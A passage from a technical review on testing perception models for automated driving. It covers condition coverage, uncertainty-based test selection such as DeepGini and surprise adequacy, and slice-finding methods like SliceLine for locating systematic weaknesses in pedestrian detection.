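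Combinatorial testing, a technique from conventional software testing, is a compromise that requires only that every pair of values appear in at least one test. Ten conditions form 45 pairs of conditions. With three values each, every pair of conditions has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so there are 405 pairs of values to cover. A single image covers 45 of them, one for each pair of conditions, so nine images would be enough if no pair repeated. In practice a few more are needed. In the scene with the child, some of the ten conditions have more or fewer than three values, which gives 11,520 full combinations. The software tool that Gladisch and colleagues used covered all possible pairs with 21 tests.

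Cheng and colleagues turned this into a measure for datasets, which they call quantitative k-projection coverage. The tester picks a small number k and looks at every choice of k conditions while ignoring the others. Each combination of values for the chosen conditions forms a cell. If n(c) is the number of images in cell c and w(c) is the number of images that the tester requires there, then

coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

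where both sums run over all possible cells. With k = 2 and w(c) = 1, this is the share of pairs that the dataset covers. The minimum in the numerator means that surplus images in one cell cannot make up for an empty one.

Take three conditions with two values each, and six test images:

| Image | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | dry | adult |
| 2 | day | dry | adult |
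| 3 | night | dry | adult |
| 4 | day | rain | child |
| 5 | night | dry | child |
| 6 | night | rain | adult |

Images 1 to 4 cover eight of the 12 pairs of values, or 67%. The missing pairs are night with rain, night with a child, dry weather with a child, and rain with an adult. Images 5 and 6 each add two of these and raise the coverage to 100%, but the test set still has no image of a child in rain at night.

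### Weights, impossible combinations and computing effort

Some conditions should be tested with more than one image. Cheng and colleagues give each value a weight, and by default multiply the weights to find how many images a cell requires. If night has a weight of 2, child has a weight of 3, and every other value has a weight of 1, the tester needs six images of children at night, three of children in rain, and one of an adult in dry weather. The requirements for all 12 cells add up to 26. The six images in the table supply 14 of these, so coverage drops from 100% to 54%.

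Other combinations cannot occur. A car on a road with one lane can't be driving in the second lane, and Gladisch and colleagues assume that a wet or icy road always shows some reflection. If these combinations counted toward the total, no test set could reach 100% coverage, so testers write rules that exclude them. The reflection rule removes 2,304 of the 11,520 full combinations but only two of the 323 pairs. An assessor should read these rules closely, because a developer can also raise coverage by declaring an inconvenient combination impossible.

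The advantage of a small k grows with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each give nearly 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (Cheng and colleagues mistakenly give 10,260 triples; the correct figure is 1,140 choices of three conditions times 27 combinations of values.) For a fixed k, the number of images that is enough for full coverage grows polynomially with the number of conditions, whereas the number needed to cover every full combination grows exponentially.

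Exclusion rules make coverage harder to compute. Computing coverage over full combinations requires counting how many the rules allow, which Cheng and colleagues show is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. For a fixed k, a program only has to check whether the rules allow at least one full combination containing each cell. Each check can still be slow in the worst case, but there are far fewer checks than full combinations, and without rules the calculation is quick.

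A simple procedure finds the smallest set of images that would complete the coverage of single values. For triples, even deciding whether one more image can raise coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Cheng and colleagues therefore add one image at a time, choosing the one that raises coverage most, so the final set may be larger than necessary. In a small example with six conditions, they started from five images and generated six more in a driving simulator. The conditions allowed 72 full combinations, but the 11 images were enough to cover all 69 possible pairs of values.

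### Coverage of existing datasets

Gladisch and colleagues already had eight versions of the scene with the child, which covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs, or 54.5%. Fifteen more tests covered the rest. They also drew scenes at random to imitate unplanned data collection. Twenty-one random scenes missed about 28 pairs on average, 50 missed about three, and 100 usually missed none. For a list this short, a tester could collect five times as many scenes at random and get nearly the same coverage. But real drives are less varied than this random draw, which picked night or an icy road about as often as any other value.

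They then measured the coverage of Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes. It has no detailed metadata about the conditions in each image, so they used its labels, which assign every pixel to a class such as road, person or tunnel. They recorded which of 34 classes each image contained. The training images covered 89.8% of the pairs and the validation images 82.9%, partly because the validation images contained no tunnels. Some gaps did not matter in practice. For example, the class for the recording car had the same value in every image, so half of its combinations could never occur. A larger dataset with 10,557 images reached 96.4%.

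These percentages look high because a pair is easy to cover. Any image that contains a person and a bridge covers that pair, whether or not the person is a child, partly hidden or barely visible. For a pedestrian detector, 96.4% coverage by this count can still leave large gaps in the conditions that matter.

An assessor can at least check such claims. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* lists three starting positions for the pedestrian, three distances, six appearances, three walking speeds, five crossing angles and three car speeds, or 2,430 combinations. It states that 25 scenarios cover all pairs. But six appearances and five angles alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them, so 25 scenarios are enough only if the developers excluded at least five of those pairs. An assessor could notice this in a few minutes and ask about it, but could not check a neuron coverage figure in the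 same way.

Coverage also helps in deciding what data to collect. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn suggests measuring coverage when a model moves to a new setting, to see whether the model is likely to transfer well and which samples it needs for retraining. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling gaps in coverage with synthetic images.

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Gladisch and colleagues tested whether test sets with higher condition coverage expose more failures in a detector. Researchers have tested neuron coverage this way, and it did badly. Condition coverage may do better, but these studies can't show that, so for now the strongest argument for it is that people can interpret it.

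### Choosing conditions by risk

Plain pair coverage gives fog on a bridge the same importance as a child at night. Weights can correct this, but someone has to choose them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) suggests putting more effort into high-risk scenarios, where risk depends on frequency, severity and controllability, meaning how easily the people involved can still prevent the harm. A child running out between parked cars may be rare, but the injury could be fatal and nobody has much time to react. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes work on lane detection that identifies the key factors and then covers their combinations. It identifies them with the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare factors two at a time.

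Großmann and colleagues considered risk when selecting tests for trains. Their program generates combinations that follow the rules of the ontology. They then select tests using estimates of how often objects and situations occur, together with a risk assessment tool. They ran the tests in a simulator and found serious defects. Perception models misread signals, and object detection failed completely in certain light. However, they don't report how many of these defects a random selection would have found, so it is unclear how much the risk estimates contributed.

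Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, thinks testing should give much more weight to how often conditions occur. He objects that combinatorial test sets ignore these frequencies, so their results are not valid for the system's intended environment. In his example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, and the opposite mix gives 86%. At Germany's ratio of about 3 dogs to 4 cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%.

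Gladisch and colleagues would probably reject this criticism, since they say they care about each individual test, not an aggregate result. They want to know whether the detector copes with a child in fog, which doesn't depend on how often fog occurs. Testers can also use the same results both to judge individual conditions and to calculate an aggregate if they keep the results for each condition separate. As Wiesbrock notes, either tester could have arrived at 90.7% by weighting cats and dogs correctly.

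The weighting requires frequencies for thousands of combinations of conditions, which hardly anyone has. Wiesbrock asks only for the frequency of each condition on its own and a description of how conditions depend on each other, for example that it is warmer in summer than in winter. An algorithm then works out the frequencies of the combinations. The quality of the result depends on these inputs, so an assessor would want to know where they came from.

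### Learned features, and relations between objects

All of these methods need a written list. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues) applies combinatorial testing to a latent space instead. A latent space is a short list of numbers into which a neural network has learned to compress each input. Testers can divide the range of each number into sections, as k-multisection coverage does with neurons, and cover combinations of sections, aiming to reach varied and rare inputs.

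A learned feature space may capture variation that no expert thought to write down. But its dimensions have no names, so an assessor would learn that the tests miss section 3 of feature 7 without knowing what that section represents. The network also learns its features from existing images, so the space probably lacks whatever those images lack. Both problems also affect neuron coverage, and they make a learned feature space better suited to finding extra test images than to arguing that the tests are complete.

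*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) proposes instead to add more structure to the list of operating conditions. It argues for describing the surroundings as a symbolic world model, which records objects, their attributes and the relations between them in a form that a program can search. Coverage would then measure which entities, attributes, relations, changes of state and patterns of interaction the tests have exercised. Test generators could vary events as well as conditions.

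A list with the values "child", "parked van" and "moving car" does not distinguish a child standing beside the van from one stepping out from behind it into the car's path. The danger depends on the relation between the three and how it changes over a second or two. Zheng and colleagues want tests to cover known failure modes, hazardous interactions, and situations near the limits of the conditions the system is meant to handle.

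The proposal is a research agenda with no supporting experiment, and it makes the counting problem worse. If a scene contains ten objects and the world model allows five possible relations between any two of them, there are 45 pairs and 225 possible relations, not counting differences in weather. Zheng and colleagues also concede that perception errors carry over into the world model, so tests that rely on it for a record of what happened may have a wrong record.

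### Conditions nobody listed

A tester can reach 100% coverage of a list of operating conditions even if the list leaves out wheelchair users. Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta (2021), in *Testing ML-based Systems*, regard such omissions as unavoidable for any system that works in an open context, such as road traffic or a railway line, because any description of that environment rests on assumptions and remains incomplete. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that developers also have to keep updating the list and its tests because the world changes.

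Supporters reply that a list of conditions can grow without requiring many more tests. Gladisch and colleagues described roads and lanes with 15 conditions, which have about 1.8 trillion possible combinations, and covered all pairs of values with 420 tests. They then added road friction as a 16th condition with four values. If all the earlier tests had used normal friction, 63 new tests were enough to cover all pairs again. If friction had varied at random in the earlier tests, nine of ten trials needed no new tests and the tenth needed one.

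Testers should let everything that is not on the list of test conditions vary as much as possible, including clothes, buildings and camera height. If one of these later turns out to matter, the existing tests will probably cover much of it. This works only for things that can vary by chance in the images, so it cannot cover a kind of vehicle that does not exist yet. Guide words like those in CV-HAZOP help experts think of more conditions beforehand, but nobody can show that they have thought of all of them. An assessor should ask how the developer will notice an unlisted condition after release, and how quickly they will add it to the tests.

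### Failures that need three or more conditions

The case for testing every pair of conditions comes from conventional software. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of spacecraft and medical software in which many errors depended on only one condition or on two together. It is doubtful whether this pattern holds for neural networks, because they combine all the pixels of an image in every calculation.

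*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes failures that might be missed by tests covering only pairs of conditions. In a simulated scene, a network detected both a pedestrian and a car. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers changed from blue to white, it missed the car. When the type of car changed as well, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. Whether it found the pedestrian therefore depended on the type of car, at least when the colours were white. Because the two colours changed together, the example doesn't establish whether two or three conditions were responsible.

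Testers can raise k, the number of conditions combined in each group. In the scene with the child, 73 tests cover all triples and 210 cover all groups of four. Ten conditions with three values each give 3,240 triples, and each image contains 120 of them. These numbers are manageable for anyone who can generate or stage the scenes, but much harder to reach by driving. If one in ten pedestrians were in the rain, one in ten in darkness, one in ten a child and one in ten partly occluded, all independently, only one in 10,000 would combine all four.

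Raising k doesn't help against a brittle model. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* points out that brittleness makes it difficult to argue that a sample of scenes covers the operating conditions well enough. As a partial answer, Cheng and colleagues suggest using coverage to make sure that every important scenario is present, and separate methods to measure how robust the network is within each scenario. That seems right, but it means that the argument needs evidence of robustness as well as full coverage.

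### Coarse values, wrong metadata and easy images

A cell for "night" may contain both a brightly lit shopping street and an unlit country road. A test set with 50 images of the street and none of the road still fills the cell. Testers can divide the values more finely, but using six values per condition instead of three increases the number of pairs from 405 to 45 × 36 = 1,620.

Wiesbrock proposes that testers can stop dividing a cell once they can assume that the model performs equally well throughout it, a rule he calls the uniformity hypothesis. They should test this assumption where they can. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians on lit roads and 20% on unlit ones, the "night" cell is too coarse. But testers can make this comparison only for recorded properties, so they may not notice an unrecorded difference within a cell.

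Errors in the metadata matter most in rare cells. Suppose that 2,000 night images show an adult and 20 show a child, and that the person or program recording the age is right 99% of the time. About 20 of the adult images end up in the cell for children at night, so roughly half of the images there are wrong, but the coverage figure doesn't change. A simulator avoids this problem because it records exactly what it puts into the scene. For real images, testers can check the rare cells by hand because they contain so few images. Programs that generate metadata make longer lists practical, but they also make mistakes of this kind.

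Even a cell with correct detections may contain only easy images. For example, a child at night might be standing under a street lamp three metres from the camera. If the detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in a cell, a single randomly drawn image has only a 10% chance of showing a miss. A tester would need 29 independent images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ is about 0.95. Each image counts towards 45 pairs at once, though, so a well-planned set of about 270 images could put 30 in each of the 405 pairs.

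The calculation assumes that the images are a random sample of all those that belong in the cell. A developer who picks them by hand may favour clear ones, either unintentionally or, under pressure, on purpose. The assessor can prevent this by asking for a large pool of candidate images and drawing the sample from it independently.

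## Choosing test images by the model's uncertainty

Drawing test images at random from a large pool is fair, but people spend most of their time labelling images the detector already handles well. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images in an hour of driving. If someone needs a minute to draw the boxes in each image, labelling them all takes 1,800 hours. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) mention in *DeepGini* that more than 49,000 workers spent about nine years labelling ImageNet. Test selection, the choice of which unlabelled images people label first, is meant to reduce this work. If a program can rank the likely failures first, testers will find many of them even if they can label only a tenth of the pool.

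### Scores computed from the output probabilities

A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and it is more likely to be wrong when these probabilities are close together. Feng and colleagues turn this into a score called DeepGini. With pᵢ for the probability of class i,

DeepGini = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Gini impurity is the chance that two classes drawn independently from the network's output probabilities differ. Entropy, a measure from information theory, is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives class i. Both are zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

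| Output probabilities | DeepGini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The tester sorts the images by score and labels them from the highest score down. Suppose the last row is for an image of a pedestrian that the network classified as background with probability 0.99. The output is wrong, but the score of 0.02 puts the image near the end of the queue, so a tester with a limited budget will never reach it.

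Two even simpler scores are one minus the highest probability, and one minus the gap between the two highest. With only two classes, all four scores depend only on the higher probability and rise as it falls, so they rank the images in the same order. A tester ranking the boxes of a detector that only separates pedestrians from background can therefore use any of the four.

### Distance from the training data

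Output probabilities can be misleadingly high on unfamiliar images, so surprise adequacy is based on the network's internal activity instead. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) run all the training images through the network and record the neurons' outputs, in practice often from a single layer. The outputs for an image x form a list of numbers a(x), which is a point in a space with one dimension per recorded neuron. A new image is surprising if its point lies far from those of the training images.

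Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) measures how crowded the space is around the new point. It places a small bell-shaped curve K on each of the n training points and averages their heights at the new one:

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(a(x) − a(xᵢ)), LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A density of 0.1 gives an LSA of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares two distances. The first, dist_a, is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image that the network puts in the same class. The second, dist_b, is the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class.

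DSA(x) = dist_a / dist_b

Suppose the network classifies a new image as a pedestrian, the nearest pedestrian in the training data is 3 units away, and that pedestrian is 6 units from the nearest image of something else. The DSA is 3/6, or 0.5. If the new image were 9 units from that pedestrian, the DSA would be 9/6, or 1.5, and there would be little basis for classifying it as a pedestrian. DSA requires classes, so Kim and colleagues do not use it for networks that output a steering angle.

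Distance from the training data is measured in the chosen layer, so it may not match a person's idea of an unusual image. For example, if a detector mistakes scooter riders for pedestrians, images of the riders may well have low surprise. A frame with a wet leaf on the lens could have very high surprise but teach the tester little. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about showing a traffic sign to a classifier of animal photographs, so they want test inputs to be surprising only up to a limit.

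### Whether elaborate scores find more failures

Researchers usually compare such scores by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), where "fault" means any wrongly classified image. If M of N images are wrong and oᵢ is the position of the i-th wrong one in the queue,

APFD = 1 − (Σ oᵢ)/(N × M) + 1/(2N)

If a model gets two of ten images wrong and the test order places those two first and third, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they come eighth and tenth, it is 0.15. A random order averages about 0.5, and the best possible order reaches 0.9. This maximum falls as the share of wrongly classified images rises, so APFD values from test sets with different error rates are not directly comparable.

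Feng and colleagues rescaled the measure so that the best possible order scores 1. On handwritten digits, DeepGini scored 0.984 in under half a second, while neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.75 scored 0.385, which is worse than a random order.

*Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) repeated the comparison with 39 methods on three image datasets and one of film reviews, training 100 networks for each. It also replaced the original experiment's adversarial images with corrupted ones. Many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class becomes slightly more probable than the correct one, which leaves the probabilities close together and makes the image easy to detect with DeepGini. On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted digits, DeepGini's APFD was 87.8%, more than ten percentage points below the original result on adversarial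 digits.

DeepGini still clearly beat neuron coverage and surprise adequacy but had no significant advantage over the simplest scores. On clean digits, DeepGini, entropy and the two scores based on the highest probabilities all had an APFD of about 98.2% and took a second or two. DSA reached 92.5% and took almost 18 minutes. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 200 times with different neurons switched off at random, did better on corrupted digits (90.6%) but slightly worse on clean ones. For choosing images to retrain on, DSA was about as good as the simple scores.

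This result has held up fairly well. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 methods in 18 settings and found no consistent advantage for recent methods over the classical scores. Entropy had an average rank of 5.8 and DeepGini 6.3, while the methods designed specifically for this task ranged from 5.8 to 10.7. *FAST* (2024), which tries to improve uncertainty scores by selecting features, had an average rank of 8.3. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the four simple scores differ by at most 0.007 on a similar measure across 14 combinations of dataset and network.

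The results for surprise adequacy in the two 2026 studies seem to conflict. Li and colleagues find that most surprise scores perform close to random selection, while Liu and colleagues find that DSA is within about 0.01 of DeepGini on every image dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from how they use the score. Liu and colleagues report DSA among the scores that rank images directly. Li and colleagues divide the range of surprise into sections and try to cover them all, so a mildly surprising image counts as much as a very surprising one. Weiss and Tonella had already found that ranking by the raw value works better than covering sections.

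Some papers report exceptions. *MetaSel* (2025) selects test images for networks adapted from an earlier one, for instance to a new camera. It compares the outputs of the old and new networks, and reports finding more errors than ten other methods across 68 test subjects. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each report that their own new method beats nearly all others in most settings. Neither comparison includes the other's method, and papers that introduce a method usually report that it performs best. A tester who starts by using the highest output probability to measure uncertainty loses little, at least for classifiers. Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Weiss and Tonella did not test any object detectors.

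### Avoiding near-copies

At 30 frames per second, a pedestrian who walks through fog for three seconds appears in 90 frames. If the detector's uncertainty is high on one of these frames, it is probably high on most of them, so they will be ranked close together at the top of the labelling queue. Labelling all 90 takes 90 times as much work as labelling one and provides little more information.

Diversity-based selection prevents this. A tester can describe each image by the model's activity in a late layer, group similar images with a clustering algorithm, and label the few images in each group that the model is most uncertain about. If there are too few groups, a rare condition may share a group with a common one and get no label. Alternatively, the tester can rank images by uncertainty and then remove those too similar to ones already chosen, as in DATIS, an existing method described by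 Li and colleagues.

Choosing test images for diversity without considering the model's uncertainty finds few failures. Weiss and Tonella repeatedly picked the image that covered the most neurons not yet covered, and in most cases the resulting order was little better than random. Diversity may be more useful for estimating a model's accuracy, which is the purpose *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) recommends it for.

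APFD does not show the problem because it counts the 90 frames as 90 successes. Liu and colleagues therefore also count how many different kinds of error a method finds, where a kind is a pair of true and predicted classes, such as a cat classified as a dog. On a dataset with 100 classes and a budget of 5% of the images, their method found 374 kinds and DeepGini found 360. This measure is no use for a pedestrian detector, which has only two kinds of error by this definition. The tester would have to group the failures by their circumstances instead.

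### Many boxes in one image, or none

An object detector returns a list of boxes, so the tester has to combine several scores into one per image. Take three street scenes and compute DeepGini for each box, treating its confidence score as the probability of a pedestrian:

| Scene | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pedestrians, each at 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Four pedestrians at 0.99 and one at 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
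| One pedestrian, whom the detector misses | 0 | none | none |

The sum favours crowded scenes, which also take longest to label. The mean dilutes the uncertainty of one doubtful pedestrian among four clear ones, and only the maximum ranks the second scene first. None of these measures ranks the third scene highly, although it contains the most dangerous error.

Detectors compute many candidate boxes and discard those with low scores, including some that contain pedestrians. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, keeping every box cut ALFNet's miss rate from 44% to 7%, so about five in six of the missed pedestrians had a matching box among those discarded. A tester can rank images by their discarded boxes, though most of these boxes will show bins, posts and shadows. The other missed pedestrians have no usable box at any score.

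Segmentation models assign a class to every pixel or laser point and always produce a score for each one, but averaging these scores can hide high uncertainty about a small object. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels fills about 0.05% of a full high-definition image, so even complete uncertainty about that person hardly changes an average dominated by road and sky.

Recent work on detectors mostly improves how testers score the boxes. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) runs the detector on several altered copies of an image and treats a box as uncertain if its class or position changes between them. It gives more weight to rare classes such as cyclists, so that common ones such as cars do not dominate the selection. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates how many errors an image contains and divides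 by the effort of labelling it, which corrects the bias towards crowded scenes. It starts from a random set of images and swaps some of them for similar ones with more expected errors, so the selection stays varied. Both methods aim to choose training images, and both score only boxes that the detector has output, so a pedestrian it misses adds nothing to the score.

*LFA* (2026) instead trains a second network to use the detector's internal activity to recognise frames where the detector has missed something. Similar earlier work trained on an average score for each frame, which can hide a single missed person. *LFA* marks a frame as an error if any labelled object has no matching box. The second network can catch a miss even when the detector outputs no box for the object, but it learns from labelled misses, so it will probably be weakest on kinds of miss absent from its training data.

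Uncertainty scores, like the common metrics, ignore how close a missed pedestrian is to the car. *Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time* (Dokania, 2022) therefore lets the tester define what counts as a hard image and ranks unlabelled images by that definition.

### Disagreement between models, sensors and frames

Another way to find a missed pedestrian is to check whether the detector found the same person in a similar image. *Failing to Learn* (2017) compares the detector's output on pairs of images, either from two cameras mounted side by side or from neighbouring frames of a video. This catches pedestrians who are detected in one image but missed in the other, although some filtering is necessary because a person may be hidden in one of the images, for example behind a parked car. The method cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame,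 which is the miss most likely to cause a collision.

A second model may detect what the first one misses. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) compares two models that classify each point from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, as moving or static. One model was trained on labelled data and the other without labels. The comparison revealed two walking pedestrians whom the model trained on labels had classified as static. In other scenes the model trained without labels was wrong, for example when it classified a parked car as moving. The paper describes a check that determines which model is wrong and can also detect cases where both are wrong but agree, which a plain comparison would miss.

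Two models that use different sensors should share fewer errors than two that use the same camera. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night may be almost invisible to a camera, but lidar supplies its own light. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much a camera detector and a lidar detector disagree about each object, and tries to explain the disagreement by the object's attributes. This gives testers a list of people whom one sensor found and the other didn't. Testers still have to label each case, because a lidar detection with no matching camera detection may be a false alarm. The list also omits anyone hidden from both sensors, such as a child behind a hedge.

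### Confident errors

The main objection to selecting by uncertainty is that it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Suppose a detector has processed 10,000 unlabelled images. It is unsure about 1,000 of them and gets 350 of those wrong. It is about 99% confident about the other 9,000 and gets 90 of those wrong. Labelling the 1,000 uncertain images finds 350 of the 440 failures, while labelling 1,000 random images would find only about 44. But the random sample would include about nine of the confident errors, and the uncertain images include none. If all 90 confident errors involved wheelchair users, a tester who labelled only the uncertain images would miss this systematic weakness.

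The detector in this example is well calibrated, at least where it is confident, because a model that is 99% sure should be wrong once in a hundred times. Better calibration would therefore not bring these errors to the top of the ranking. Poor calibration does not always affect the ranking either. Weiss and Tonella note that output probabilities usually understate the risk of an error, but a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, which stays nearly the same if every confidence score is too high by a similar amount.

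Calibration that varies between conditions is more harmful because it puts images in the wrong order. If a score of 0.9 means 95% correct by day but 70% correct at night, a night image scoring 0.9 will be ranked after a day image scoring 0.8, even though the night image is more likely to be wrong. Testers can reduce this problem by ranking day and night images separately and dividing the budget between them, which requires image metadata but no bounding boxes.

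The simple scores can fail badly on adversarial images. In Li and colleagues' experiments, half of the images in some test sets came from a mix of five attacks. On small colour photographs, DeepGini's APFD dropped to 49.6%, no better than a random order. This does not contradict Weiss and Tonella's argument that attacks make errors easy to find, because their argument concerns attacks that make the smallest change that works. Some attacks keep changing the image beyond that point and leave the network confident in the wrong class. Few pedestrians will look like this to a camera by chance, so the result is better evidence about the scores than about failures on the street.

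Li and colleagues respond by combining two scores. The first is high when the labelled training images near the test image in a late layer suggest that another class is nearly as plausible as the predicted one. The second is high when the predicted class has few training images in that region, even if no other class is nearly as plausible. A confident prediction on an unfamiliar image therefore still gets a high combined score. The method had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 settings and the second best in the other four. It improved on the simple scores by just under 6% on average.

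Liu and colleagues use the network's own history. They keep 30 versions of the network saved at different points of training and measure how far each one's output for an image differs from the final output:

distance = ½ × Σ |pᵢ(earlier) − pᵢ(final)|

If the final network outputs 0.99/0.01 and an earlier version output 0.6/0.4, the distance is 0.39. The method averages this distance over the saved versions, adds a term for the gap between the two highest final probabilities, and ranks the inputs by the result. On one image dataset it scored 0.952 on the paper's measure of early detection, compared with 0.942 for DeepGini. On film reviews, the score rose from 0.725 to 0.844 with one of two networks. The method also remained competitive on networks trained in ways that make them less overconfident. An outside assessor could use it only if the developer had kept the earlier versions and was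 willing to share them.

*A3Rank* (2024) also specifically targets high-confidence failures, using altered copies of each image. All three methods depend on a confident error leaving a sign elsewhere, whether in nearby training data, in earlier versions of the network or in its response to small changes. An error caused by an accidental cue, such as a zebra crossing, may leave no such sign if the network learned the cue early and applies it consistently.

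Confident errors also complicate the decision when to stop labelling. *AdaStop* (2026) works down a list sorted by DeepGini and stops when the share of errors among recently labelled images falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding an error. If a label costs 1 euro and finding an error is worth 20, labelling stops when fewer than one in 20 recent images contains an error. That may be sensible for improving a product, but it leaves unlabelled the images on which the model is most confident. Few people would value finding a missed pedestrian at only 20 euros, and a higher value would keep the labelling going for much longer. Testers who want to know about errors at the end of the list should set aside part of the budget for images drawn at random from there. In the example above, 300 random images from the confident 9,000 would contain about three errors. Comparing those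 three might be enough to show that wheelchair users are the problem.

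## Finding groups of images on which the model fails

An engineer can compare three failures by eye, but a large test can produce hundreds. Any single missed pedestrian teaches the engineer little, because the cause could be the coat, the light, the distance or chance. A statement such as "the detector misses 30% of people in dark clothing beyond 30 metres" is much more useful, because anyone can check it on new images, developers can collect more training images of that kind, and an assessor can ask whether the car would still stop in time.

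A systematic weakness is a slice of the data on which the model does clearly worse than on the rest. There are two main ways to look for one. If the test data include metadata (recorded properties such as time of day or degree of occlusion), a program can search combinations of these properties for high error rates. Without metadata, a program can cluster the images by how a neural network represents them, but a person or another model then has to describe what the images in each cluster have in common.

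### Searching combinations of metadata

The search starts from a table with one row per labelled pedestrian. One column records whether the detector missed the pedestrian (1) or not (0), and the others hold the metadata.

1. Divide each continuous property into ranges, for example distance into under 10, 10 to 30, and over 30 metres.
2. Form a slice for every single value, such as "night", and compute its size and miss rate.
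3. Discard slices below a minimum size and rank the rest.
4. Combine values in pairs, such as "night" and "dark clothing", and repeat steps 2 and 3. Go on to triples and larger combinations up to a chosen depth.

These combinations are the cells that testers count when they measure coverage of the operating conditions, but the search also uses the detector's errors in each one. For the earlier list of ten conditions with three values each, a search of all combinations of up to three conditions covers 3,675 slices.

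*SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searches much larger tables without missing any of the worst slices. Adding a condition never increases the number of images or misses in a slice, so if "night and rain" is already below the minimum size, the program can skip every combination that contains it. The miss rate can go up or down as conditions are added, so the program also calculates the highest score that a combination could reach, and skips the combination if that score would not put it among the worst slices found so far.

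The score balances how bad a slice is against how large it is. With n for the number of pedestrians in the table, |S| for the number in the slice, and ē for the average error,

score(S) = α × (ē(S)/ē(all) − 1) − (1 − α) × (n/|S| − 1)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. SliceLine reports only slices that score above zero. Take the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, of whom the detector misses 2.76% overall and 40% of the 200 who are partly hidden at dusk. With α = 0.95, the score of this slice is 0.95 × 13.5 − 0.05 × 49, or about 10.4.

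The weight α strongly affects which slices SliceLine reports. The printed algorithm sets α to 0.5, but at that value no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more misses than the whole dataset. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applies SliceLine to pedestrians and sets α to 0.95. A small slice then has to contain a little over 5% of all misses to score above zero, however high its miss rate. Suppose the 10,000 pedestrians include 100 wheelchair users and the detector misses ten of them. Their miss rate is 10%, more than three times the average, but ten is only 3.6% of the 276 misses, so the slice scores −2.5 and the program doesn't report it. With α at 0.99, the slice scores 1.6.

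The minimum size has a similar effect. SliceLine's default is 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger, so with 10,000 pedestrians a slice of 99 wheelchair users would drop out at step 3. These settings suit a developer who wants to reduce the total number of errors. An assessor worried about rare groups should ask for both values.

Slice Finder, an earlier program from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), tests effect size and statistical significance separately. Effect size is commonly the difference between the average errors inside and outside the slice, divided by the typical spread of the errors. For the partly hidden pedestrians at dusk, it is 0.38/0.36, or about 1.05, which is large. The effect size test is necessary because very small differences become statistically significant in large datasets. With 100,000 pedestrians in each of two groups, miss rates of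 2.0% and 2.2% differ significantly, but the effect size is only 0.014 and few engineers would act on the difference.

Slice Finder reports a slice only if no broader slice passes both tests. This keeps the list short, but Sagadeeva and Boehm object that it may hide the most interesting slices. For example, if "night" passes with a miss rate of 6%, Slice Finder would not report "child at night", even if its miss rate were 40%.

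### Chance findings

A significance test at the usual 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 of the slices on which the detector does no worse than usual. Among 3,675 slices, it would therefore flag about 184 even if the detector were equally good on all of them.

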